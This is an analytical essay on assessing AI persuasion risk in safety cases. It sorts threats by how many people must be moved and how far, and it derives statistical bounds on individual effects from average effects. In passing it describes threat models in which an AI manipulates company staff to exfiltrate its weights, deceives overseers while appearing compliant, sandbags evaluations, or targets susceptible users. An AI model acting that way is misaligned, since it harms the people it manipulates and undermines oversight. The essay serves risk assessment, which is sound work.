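# Persuasion threats that need a mass opinion shift and persuasion threats that need one person

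## What an inability argument about persuasion claims, and what experiments measure

Persuasion by artificial intelligence is the use of an AI system, most often a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people believe or do. Researchers and governments worry that a chatbot might tilt an election, draw someone into violent extremism, talk a payments clerk into wiring money to a thief, recruit an employee to leak secrets, or win over an official. Developers who follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

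A developer facing that duty can argue that its safeguards will stop the harm, or make the simpler argument that the model does not persuade well enough to cause it. The evidence for the simpler argument is usually an average over many volunteers who chatted with the model. How strongly that average supports the argument depends on how many people someone would have to move to cause the harm, and how far.

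### Safety cases and inability arguments

Arguments of this sort belong in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The practice grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that companies could follow every design rule without thoroughly examining whether the plant was safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Some engineers think safety cases give false comfort, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, nonetheless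 finds them in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model creates no unacceptable risk through persuasion". Evidence is anything that directly supports a claim, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. An argument connects the two. Decomposition, a common type of argument, splits a broad claim into narrower ones, for example one for each threat, and holds only if the list of threats is complete. Substitution, another common type, replaces an untestable claim with a similar, testable one, and holds only if the test resembles the real situation in the ways that matter. A good safety case also lists its "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

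Suppose a developer wants to show that its model could not persuade a bank employee to hand over a password, and its evidence is an experiment in which volunteers' views on tax policy shifted by two points on average. The argument depends on treating the volunteers' average shift as evidence of how the employee would respond. This inference could fail because a few volunteers may have shifted a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

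An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it could not cause a given harm even if it or its user tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares it with three other kinds of argument, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber will not steal the diamond because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond (deference). An inability argument is attractive because it does not rely on safeguards, but this also makes it demanding, since the model must be incapable of the harm in any realistic setting, even with every safeguard off and a determined user.

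Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail as models improve, and in persuasion this has partly happened. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the models changed more minds than either group. A developer can hardly argue now that its model is harmless because skilled people are more persuasive, at least in typed conversation. It has to argue that the model still falls short of what a particular harm requires.

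### Why developers test a stand-in

A direct test of that claim would require trying to defraud or radicalize someone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, rule this out on ethical grounds. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, investments or nutritional supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants had only a small bonus payment to lose. The study is a proxy evaluation, which tests a safer or easier task to gather evidence about a dangerous one.

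AI developers often use proxies to test for dangerous abilities, but most proxies for abilities other than persuasion don't involve human subjects. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, argue that a realistic test of manipulation needs human subjects. A developer can also argue indirectly that a model cannot manipulate people, by showing that it lacks a required skill, such as long-range planning or a grasp of what other people believe. They consider this argument weaker because it assumes that the list of required skills covers every way of manipulating someone. For direct tests, they offer an illustrative threshold of 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task. This threshold limits the model's success rate, which is a different quantity from an average shift in opinion, and a developer cannot infer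 one from the other.

A proxy task can support an inability argument only if failing it implies failing the real task, as someone who cannot lift ten kilograms cannot lift fifty. The failure also has to be genuine, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to train the model specifically for the proxy task before concluding that it cannot do it. They also want a margin of safety, with the model failing even at much easier versions. A model might also underperform on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that, in general, the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

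### The standard experiment

Most persuasion studies share one design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it on an unusually large scale, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again, and the researchers subtracted the control group's mean final score from the AI group's.

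The average effect is the mean outcome among people assigned to the persuader minus the mean outcome among people assigned to a control. An invented experiment on ten people shows the arithmetic.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 52, 42, 52, 62, 82 | +32, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 58 |
| Control | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 25, 39, 52, 63, 81 | +5, −1, +2, +3, +1 | 52 |

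The average effect is 58 − 52 = 6 points. The AI group rose by 8 points on average, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, and the subtraction removes that drift. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because, in a large sample, it makes the two groups alike at the start. A difference at the end then comes from the conversation or from chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the sample grows.

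The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Calculating it means squaring each number's distance from the mean, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The changes in the AI group have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 12, because one person rose by 32 points and four rose by 2. In the control group the standard deviation is 2. Some studies also express effects in standard deviations of the starting scores. That standard deviation is 20 here, so an effect of 6 points equals 0.3 standard deviations.

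The AI may have moved one person by about 30 points, but nobody knows what that person would have answered after a chat about something else. This is why nobody can directly observe the individual effect, which is how far one person moves because of the persuader.

A percentage point is the unit for differences between percentages. If three of the five people in the AI group sign a petition and two of the five in the control group do, the shares are 60% and 40%, so the effect is 20 percentage points, even though the AI group produced 50% more signatures. Researchers also use percentage points for the 0 to 100 opinion scale. The average effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments was 9.4 percentage points, which means that opinions ended up an average of 9.4 points further along the scale, not that 9.4% of people changed their minds.

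The measured effect also depends on the control group. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with the AI about travel, so the effect compares persuasion with no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their effects measure how much more a chatbot persuades people than one-sided text does. A model could look weak by that measure and still have a large effect compared with no persuasion.

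The latest experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, found a larger average effect of 13.9 points. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% ended up supporting it, though a move from 49 to 51 was enough to count. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect in that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. All the participants had volunteered, and people who would refuse a conversation with an AI may respond differently.

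### What counts as persuasion

Researchers mostly use "persuasion" to mean influence on someone's beliefs or actions that works through their own thinking and that they could in principle resist. Manipulation is persuasion that exploits biases or misrepresents facts in a way that damages the person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that works by giving someone a false belief. These definitions follow El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, and Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, who leave open whether deception by a machine requires anything like an intention to deceive.

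Rational persuasion and manipulation can occur together, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same session. The standard experiment does not separate the two, because it measures how much people changed their minds, not why. Counting manipulative tactics does not solve this problem, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Dassanayake and colleagues count bribery and blackmail as manipulation, but an experiment in which a chatbot argues about tax policy tests neither.

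Changing someone's attitude is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across the versions of the chatbot they tried, they detected no correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing. They compared only fifteen versions in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the strategy that changed attitudes most, supplying facts about the issue, increased signing least. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

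These results are a problem for an inability argument that rests on attitudes alone, because a model that barely shifts opinion may still push people who are already inclined to act into acting. But signing a petition carries little risk, and the results don't show whether a chatbot could get someone to do something that might lose them their job or their freedom.

### Two models with the same average effect

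Suppose two models, Broad and Narrow, each talk to 1,000 people who would otherwise all score 40. Broad moves everyone by one point, so all 1,000 score 41. Narrow moves one person in fifty by fifty points and has no effect on the rest, so 20 score 90 and 980 still score 40. The mean is 41 either way, so each model has an average effect of one point.

Suppose somebody wants an employee to leak a file. This is an any-few threat, which requires a large shift in one or a few people, no matter who they are. Broad is useless for this, however many employees it talks to. If employees respond as the volunteers did, Narrow would on average move two people by fifty points if it talked to everyone in a company of 100. Radicalization and much fraud have the same structure.

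A mass-shift threat, such as swinging an election, needs to shift many people's opinions, though perhaps each only slightly. Broad is useful here because its one-point shift changes the votes of people who sit just short of the line between two candidates. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, that is about one in a hundred, enough to decide a very close race. Narrow could also help the same campaign by converting a few firm opponents.

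If the harm depends on one particular official, it is a named-target threat. Broad fails again. Narrow has a 2% chance of succeeding if the attacker knows nothing about who is susceptible. Those odds are poor for the attacker, but they are twenty times the 0.1% success rate that Dassanayake and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

A developer that published only the average effect would report the same number for Broad and Narrow. It could not infer from that number that its model is unable to recruit an insider, because the inference would be right for Broad and wrong for Narrow. The standard deviation of the individual effects would distinguish the two models, since it is zero for Broad and seven for Narrow. But an experiment records only people's answers, which also vary for reasons unrelated to the model.

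## How to sort a threat by the number of people and the size of the shift it needs

Broad is more dangerous than Narrow in a close election but less dangerous in a company that keeps secrets. A developer therefore has to work out what a threat requires before it can learn much from test results. This belongs in the threat model, which states the route from a model's capability to a harm, including who acts, on whom, and what must succeed. Six facts about that route are enough to sort the threat.

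### What to write down

The target pool (N) is the number of people the persuader can reach whose persuasion would serve the threat. If a thief wants a company's source code, the pool excludes a receptionist who has no access to it and an engineer who ignores messages from strangers. The required successes (K) are the number of people in the pool who must shift for the harm to occur. The required shift is how far each of them must move, in belief or action. Warming slightly to a rival candidate is a small shift, and wiring an employer's money to a stranger is a large one.

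It also matters whether the targets are interchangeable, for example whether another engineer will do if one refuses. The number of attempts matters too. It may be far smaller than the pool of targets, because one target who reports an approach can stop further attempts and because reaching people is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. The last entry is the harm per success. Each scam victim loses money whether or not anyone else falls for it, but a converted voter affects the election result only if enough others convert too.

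Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, applied similar tests to 112 pieces of false content that AI had, or may have, helped to produce. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. In 24 of those cases, too few people believed the claim, so the successes fell short of K. In six others, the believers lacked the capacity or motivation to act, so persuading them did not advance a threat and they did not belong in N.

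### The formulas

The success probability (p) is the chance that one attempt on one person produces the required shift. A model has no single p, because p depends on who the target is and what they have to do.

Suppose the persuader approaches everyone in the pool once, p is the same for all of them, and nobody's response affects anybody else's. The expected number of successes is Np. Each person resists with probability 1 − p, so all of them resist with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

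1 − (1 − p)^N

If the harm needs K successes, the calculation has to count the ways of getting them. There are C(N, k) = N! / (k!(N − k)!) ways to choose which k people give way, and each has probability p^k (1 − p)^(N − k). Adding these up from K to N gives the binomial tail, the chance of at least K successes:

P(at least K) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), for k = K, K + 1, …, N

If the persuader can approach only part of the pool, N in all three formulas becomes the number of people approached. The table below sets p at 0.1%, which Dassanayake and colleagues use as an example of a threshold below which they would accept an inability argument.

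| People approached | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

A limit on p limits risk only if the number of attempts is also stated. Dassanayake and colleagues also give the example of a developer that tolerates at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model will copy its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of the company. If each attempt to manipulate an employee had a 0.1% chance of leading to this, a single attempt in a year would carry 1,000 times the tolerated risk. The developer would also have to show that the model almost never tries, which goes beyond an inability argument.

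People differ in how easily they give way, so an average p can understate the danger even when it is correct. If 100 employees each have a 1% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If one employee is certain to give way and the other 99 never would, the average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one gives way is 100%, and a persuader who knew whom to approach would need only one attempt. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on user feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation.

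### When people move together

The assumption most likely to fail is that each employee is persuaded independently. Suppose the same 100 employees all take advice from one AI system, which has a 1% chance of persuading all of them and a 99% chance of persuading none. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of persuading at least one employee falls from 63% to 1%, and the chance of persuading a majority rises from almost zero to 1%. This kind of dependence therefore helps a persuader who needs many people but hurts one who needs only a single person, whoever that is.

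A plausible worry is that senior people will share an adviser. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes executives, regulators and safety leads who all rely on AI systems for analysis, and a model that discredits safety objections when it advises the executives while appearing compliant to the engineers. These people would be checking one another's judgment against the same source, so multiplying together the chances of fooling each of them would badly underestimate the risk of fooling them all.

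Conversation among the targets can help or hinder the persuader. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an AI system that gradually builds an informal network of employees who argue on its behalf, so that each convert makes the next person easier to persuade. But employees might also discuss their conversations with the system and realize what it is doing. Repeated attempts on one person aren't independent either. A refusal is some evidence that the person is hard to persuade, so ten attempts on one official are usually less likely to succeed than one attempt on each of ten officials, unless the early conversations build trust that the later ones exploit.

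### The three classes

The first step in sorting a threat is to ask whether the people who must be persuaded could be replaced by others. If they couldn't, because the harm needs a particular person or a majority of a small body, the threat is named-target, and the risk depends almost entirely on p for those people. If they could, the class depends on K. The threat is any-few if one or a few successes are enough, and a large pool can then make up for a tiny p. It is mass-shift if the harm needs many successes. No exact value of K separates a few from many, but most threats are not close to the line.

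| Threat | Pool (N) | Required successes (K) | Required shift | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation: voters | Voters the campaign reaches | Enough to overturn the margin | Small for the undecided | Mass-shift | All votes count equally, and one rarely decides |
| Election manipulation: an official | One | One | Large | Named-target | Only this official has the power |
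| Radicalization: a lone attacker | Very many users | One | Very large | Any-few | One attacker can kill, whoever it is |
| Radicalization: a movement | Very many users | Thousands | Large | Mass-shift | The movement's power comes from its numbers |
| Fraud: a bulk scam | Very many recipients | One for each loss | Large | Any-few | Any victim's money will do |
| Fraud: a payment clerk | One or two at the chosen firm | One | Large | Named-target | Nobody else can release the money |
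| Insider recruitment | Everyone with access | One | Very large | Any-few | Any of them can copy the file |
| Official capture: one official | One | One | Large | Named-target | The decision belongs to the office |
| Official capture: a committee | Its members | A majority | Large | Named-target | No outsider has a vote |

A developer cannot sort a threat by its name, because "fraud", "radicalization" and "election interference" each cover two rows in different classes. The victim's job doesn't determine the class either. A thief who wants one firm's money needs to persuade that firm's clerk, but a thief who writes to clerks at 10,000 firms and doesn't care which of them pays poses an any-few threat. Insider recruitment changes from an any-few threat to one that needs a specific person when only one employee holds the password.

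The class also depends on what the developer counts as harm. If the loss of one pensioner's savings counts, K is one. If only losses large enough to disturb a national economy count, K is in the thousands, and the same scam becomes a mass-shift threat with a large required shift. Both choices are defensible, but the developer has to state in the safety case which one it has made.

Threats that target very different numbers of people can have the same expected loss if the harm per success also differs. A scam sent to a million people, with a 0.01% chance of success on each, would catch 100 victims on average and take £50,000 if each lost £500. An attempt on one clerk with a 1% chance of success and £5 million at stake has the same expected loss. The scammer can count on roughly £50,000, though, while the thief who targets the clerk will get nothing 99 times in 100. Halving the number of scam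 messages would halve the expected loss from the scam but would not reduce the risk from the attempt on the clerk.

The reasoning behind the any-few class appears in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), which says that on the gravest criminal topics "even a low rate of persuading people can cause serious harm". The paper tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from harmless opinions to abduction for ransom. Claude 4 Opus, a comparatively cautious model, still tried in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. This is evidence that some models are willing, but anyone who argues that a model is unable to persuade people already assumes that it tries, and the test doesn't provide a value for p.

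### Election interference, worked through

In a hypothetical district, a candidate is on course to lose by 1,000 votes. The candidate's campaign can get 20,000 of the rival's supporters to each chat with a model once.

N is 20,000, not the whole electorate. K is 501, because each supporter who switches sides closes the gap by two. The required shift is whatever changes a person's vote, which may be slight for someone who was wavering. The voters are interchangeable, the campaign has one attempt on each, and no single success does any harm. This is therefore a mass-shift threat, and it succeeds on average only if p exceeds 501/20,000, or about 2.5%.

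In a pool this large, the binomial probability of reaching 501 switches changes abruptly when p is near 2.5%. With p at 2%, the campaign expects 400 switches, with a standard deviation of about 20, and its chance of reaching 501 is less than one in a million. With p at 3%, it expects 600, and its chance is over 99.99%. A developer that could show p to be safely below 2.5% would have a strong inability argument for this threat. The argument would be weaker than these figures imply, because a scandal in the last week could weaken the loyalties of thousands of voters at once.

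Now suppose the campaign stops trying to persuade voters and instead targets the official who certifies the count. N and K are both one. The required shift is very large, because the official would be risking prison. Nobody else in the district can take the official's place as the target, so this is a named-target threat. The campaign may get many conversations, but all with the same person. One success could cause all of the harm, unless a court or a recount reversed it.

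All three formulas now reduce to p, so the plot's chance of success is 0.1% if p is 0.1% and 5% if p is 5%, with no abrupt change to help the developer. The voters' p cannot be used for the official, because the plot needs the official to do something very different from what it needs of voters. If the plot would work with any one of 50 officials across the state, it becomes an any-few threat, and at 0.1% each, the chance that at least one is persuaded is 4.9%.

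### Common sorting errors

Both versions end in the same stolen election, so the number of people a threat harms does not show how many people someone must persuade. The most common mistake is to treat a threat as mass-shift because its consequences are large. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues grouped the possible outcomes of the false content by who could be affected: one specific individual in one case, unconnected individuals in eight, members of a particular community in ten, and a large part of society in 39. Social unrest belongs in the last group, but a few dozen people can start a riot, so a developer who took K from such a list would set it far too high.

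Counting the wrong pool of people can exaggerate a threat or hide it. If a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 0.1% chance (p) of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But if only two of them can open the relevant system, the chance that either gives way is 0.2%. Reviewers of a safety case should ask how many people have access to the system.

Some threats have several steps, and people sort them by whichever step they notice. *AI company insiders can bias models for election*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a route that begins inside an AI company and ends with a large number of voters. Persuading the voters is a mass-shift threat. Winning over the insiders is an any-few or named-target threat, but if they act of their own accord, that step involves no persuasion. Blocking one step is enough to stop a threat like this, so the developer should sort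 each step separately and say which one it claims the model cannot manage.

The measure can also fail to match the threat. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the danger as large-scale shifts in the attitudes of the public or of AI agents, but reports the average shift in opinion and the rate of successful persuasion in an experiment on reversing attitudes. These two measures rank models differently. Doubao-Seed-1.8 produced a larger average shift than Qwen3-Max (3.64 against 3.25) but succeeded less often (82.2% of cases against 95.5%). Which model is more dangerous depends on the threat, and neither measure includes how many people a model could reach. A success rate that high also suggests that the standard for success was easy to meet, so it shouldn't be used as the p for recruiting a spy.

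### How other writers divide the field

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". These two targets correspond roughly to mass-shift and named-target threats. The any-few class fits awkwardly, since a lonely teenager whom a chatbot talks into an attack is neither a population nor a decision-maker. The case could be read as targeting a large population and succeeding with one member, but that would group it with swinging an election, which needs very different evidence.

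Elsewhere the Code lists general features of serious risks, and two of them come closer. A risk is "reach-dependent" if it grows with the model's reach, and has "asymmetric impact" if a small number of actors or events can trigger it. An any-few threat has both features. But the "actors" might be the attackers rather than the people they persuade, so "asymmetric impact" is not quite a statement about K.

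In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy asks for a taxonomy that names concrete threats to elections. Its examples include personalised advertisements and synthetic calls that discourage people from voting, both of which target voters. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* gives the manipulation of leaders its own entry. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) puts convincing one specific person and persuading the masses in a single "loose family of abilities" rather than dividing them by number.

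Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, giving more weight to its modest visible effects than to its success in experiments. That weighting is reasonable for mass-shift threats, which tend to leave public traces. Visible effects are weaker evidence about threats that need one person, because outsiders might never learn that a chatbot had privately persuaded an official.

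Writers disagree about which class matters most. The post on AI company insiders argues for elections, because American margins are slim enough that few people need to be persuaded, and the results, such as lifetime appointments to the Supreme Court, are hard to reverse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to doubt this, including the cost of distribution, people's exposure to competing views, and the little evidence AI providers found, when they investigated influence operations, that people widely shared the content. It also says that research has moved from broadcasting misleading content at scale towards subtler manipulation, such as flattery and emotional exploitation.

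Others think the number of people is irrelevant. According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), Sotala argued in 2018 that a highly capable manipulator could cause catastrophe by influencing a few powerful people. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum post, asks whether such an AI would need "vast hordes" of followers if it could win over the head of an AI company. The post also suggests backing several ambitious people and concentrating on those who make progress, which would change the threat from one that needs a particular person to one that needs any few. When an acquaintance objected that society adapts and pushes back, the post's author answered that Lenin and Bonaparte took power anyway. But these examples show only that some people seize power, and the post concedes that most who try fail. Dassanayake and colleagues worry about less powerful targets, and think that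 the risk of an AI company's own model manipulating its staff is neglected compared with misuse by outsiders.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different entries in the threat model. People who focus on elections point to how little each voter has to move, while people who focus on leaders point to how much harm one success would do. The argument about leaders is harder to assess because its proponents offer no measured value of p for a chief executive or a minister, and multiplying a very large harm by an unknown probability could give almost any result.

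## What an average effect says about individuals

In the Broad and Narrow example, everyone would otherwise have scored 40, so anyone who ended on 90 must have moved fifty points. Real volunteers start with different opinions, so someone who ends on 90 may have moved a long way or may have held that view for years. Asking for opinions beforehand helps, but opinions can still drift without the model's influence, as the control group's did in the ten-person experiment.

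### Why a trial reveals the mean but not the spread

Let Y(1) be the score a person would give after talking to the persuader, and Y(0) the score they would give after the control conversation. The individual effect is D = Y(1) − Y(0), but a trial records only one of the two scores for each person.

Researchers can still estimate the mean of D, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

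mean of D = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

Thanks to random assignment, the two means can come from different people. The spread has no such shortcut. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

var(D) = var(Y(1)) + var(Y(0)) − 2 cov(Y(1), Y(0))

The last term, the covariance, measures how closely the two scores go together in the same person, which no trial can measure.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes a website where the click rate is 50% under both the old design and the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, nobody can work out how many people a change put off, even with unlimited data, unless everyone with the same recorded characteristics behaves identically under one of the designs. Broad and Narrow were easy to tell apart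 because all their volunteers would have behaved identically without the model.

### How many people could have moved fifty points

A trial can still limit how many people moved a long way, if the developer is willing to add an assumption. Suppose the average effect is one point and nobody moves backwards, that is, away from the position the model argues for. If a share s of people move at least 50 points, they contribute at least 50s to the average. Nobody else subtracts anything, so 50s cannot exceed 1, and s cannot exceed 2%. This is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative:

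P(D ≥ a) ≤ (mean of D) / a

Narrow reaches this limit exactly, and a larger average raises it. With the average of 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, up to 18.8% of people could have moved 50 points.

If some people do move backwards, the 2% limit no longer holds. An average of one point is compatible with 10% of people moving forward by 50 points while the other 90% move back by about 4.4, since 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 4.4 is roughly 1. With no assumptions about how people move, up to 67% could move forward by 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100, if the other 33% moved back by the full 100. The average alone does not rule this out, though nobody believes that people behave this way.

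A developer could instead assume a value for the standard deviation of the individual effects, σ. Write μ for their mean and k for the distance from the mean to the shift in question. Cantelli's inequality then gives

P(D − μ ≥ k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a square, which is never negative. For any c > 0, a person with D − μ ≥ k also has (D − μ + c)² ≥ (k + c)². The mean of (D − μ + c)² is σ² + c², so the share of such people is at most (σ² + c²) / (k + c)². This bound is smallest when c = σ²/k, which gives the formula.

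If individual effects have a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 15, a shift of 50 points is 49 above the mean. At most 225 / (225 + 2,401), or about 8.6%, of people can then shift by 50 points or more. This maximum occurs when 8.6% of people move forward by 50 points and everyone else moves back by 3.6.

If the individual effects also follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 50 points is 3.27 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 0.05% of people move that far.

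| Assumption added to an average effect of one point | Share who could move 50 points or more |
|---|---|
| None, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Up to 67% |
| Nobody moves backwards | Up to 2% |
| Individual effects have a standard deviation of 15 | Up to 8.6% |
| The same standard deviation, and a normal distribution | About 0.05% |
| Everybody moves by the same amount | None |

Someone who needs to move any one of 100 employees by 50 points has about a 5% chance of success under the normal distribution and over a 99.9% chance at Cantelli's limit. The two cases have the same mean and standard deviation and differ only in the assumed shape of the distribution, which can't be inferred from the mean.

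### A small shift among rare people

Some threats depend on people who are already close to doing something drastic. Suppose willingness to act is normally distributed and one person in 100,000 is beyond the threshold for acting. That threshold is then about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives two figures for the size of a plausible shift. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

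At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 100 of ten million users are beyond the threshold. If everybody's willingness rose by 0.034 standard deviations, that number would rise to about 116. A rise of 0.36 standard deviations would make it about 471. The relative increase is much larger than the shift suggests because a normal curve falls steeply so far from its centre, which puts many more people just short of the threshold than beyond it.

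These figures rest on three strong assumptions. The first is that the normal curve holds several standard deviations out, where surveys contain almost nobody. The second, which is doubtful, is that a shift in views on economic policy carries over to willingness to do something drastic. The third is that everyone moves by the same amount, which could make the result too low. Suppose the average shift is still 0.034, but individual shifts vary normally around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, regardless of where people start. Then about 2.5 in 100,000 people are beyond the threshold. The variation between people adds far more to this number than the average shift does, and it can't be seen from the average alone.

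### What the full set of answers adds

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing all the answers in the two groups instead of only the means. The simplest case is a yes-or-no act, such as signing a petition. Suppose 60% of the AI group and 40% of the control group sign. Then between 20% and 60% of the AI group signed because of the AI. The lower bound is the difference between the groups, and the upper bound is everyone in the AI group who signed. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2023) discusses a related quantity, the persuasion rate, which is the share of people persuaded among those who would not otherwise have acted. Since 40% sign without the AI, those people make up the other 60%, and the persuasion rate is between 33% and 100%.

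Knowing more about the volunteers can narrow this range a great deal, as Kallus and *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) point out. Suppose half of the volunteers already support the cause, and the AI raises signing from 75% to 95% among supporters and from 5% to 25% among the rest. Overall, signing still rises from 40% to 60%. But only 25% of the supporters would not have signed without the AI, and only 25% of the others sign after talking to it. The AI therefore persuaded between 20% and 25% of the volunteers.

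If nobody in the control group acts, the average effect is exactly the share of people the AI persuaded, apart from sampling error. For example, if one person in 1,000 in the AI group acts, the AI persuaded 0.1% of people. An average effect on a yes-or-no act is much better evidence than an average on an opinion scale because it is a difference in the share of people who acted. It supports an inability argument only if the act is the one the threat requires, or an easier one.

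On an opinion scale, the control and AI groups' answers can still limit how many people could have moved a long way. Anyone the AI moved up by 50 points or more either would have scored below 30 without it or scored at least 80 with it. If 3% of the control group score below 30 and 2% of the AI group score 80 or more, at most 5% of people can have moved that far. Statisticians call the general version of this limit the Makarov bounds. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) gives the formula, which uses whichever cut-off produces the tightest limit.

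The bounds are less useful when opinions vary widely. Suppose the scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The average effect is zero, but the bounds allow half of the people to have moved up by 50 points. That would happen if everyone in the lower half moved up by 50 and everyone in the upper half moved down by 50, which would leave the spread of scores unchanged. However, *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single pairing of the two sets of scores reaches the limit for every size of shift.

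A quicker check compares the standard deviations of the control group and the AI group. According to *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022), the standard deviation of the individual effects must lie between the difference between the two groups' standard deviations and their sum. If the control group's is 20 and the AI group's is 25, the individual effects have a standard deviation of at least 5, so people responded differently. If both are 20, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anything from 0 to 40, so a developer cannot conclude that everyone responded alike.

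Some researchers report quantile effects, which compare people of the same rank in the two groups, such as the median person in each. The ten-person experiment shows why a quantile effect is not an individual effect.

| Rank by final score | AI group | Control group | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Second | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Middle | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Fourth | 62 | 63 | −1 |
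| Highest | 82 | 81 | 1 |

Suppose each person in the AI group would otherwise have answered like the control volunteer with the same starting score. Then the individual effects were 27, 3, 0, −1 and 1. The largest quantile effect is only 17, because the person who moved furthest overtook someone else in the AI group, and comparing the groups by rank therefore pairs that person with a different control volunteer.

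Quantile effects equal individual effects only if persuasion leaves everyone's rank unchanged, an assumption called rank invariance. Without it, quantile effects tend to make individual effects look smaller than they were. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) shows that the average square of the quantile effects cannot exceed the average square of the individual effects. Kaji and Cao show that quantile effects are still informative without rank invariance. The effects at the two lowest quantiles average 15 points, so the two people who would otherwise have scored lowest must have gained at least that much on average.

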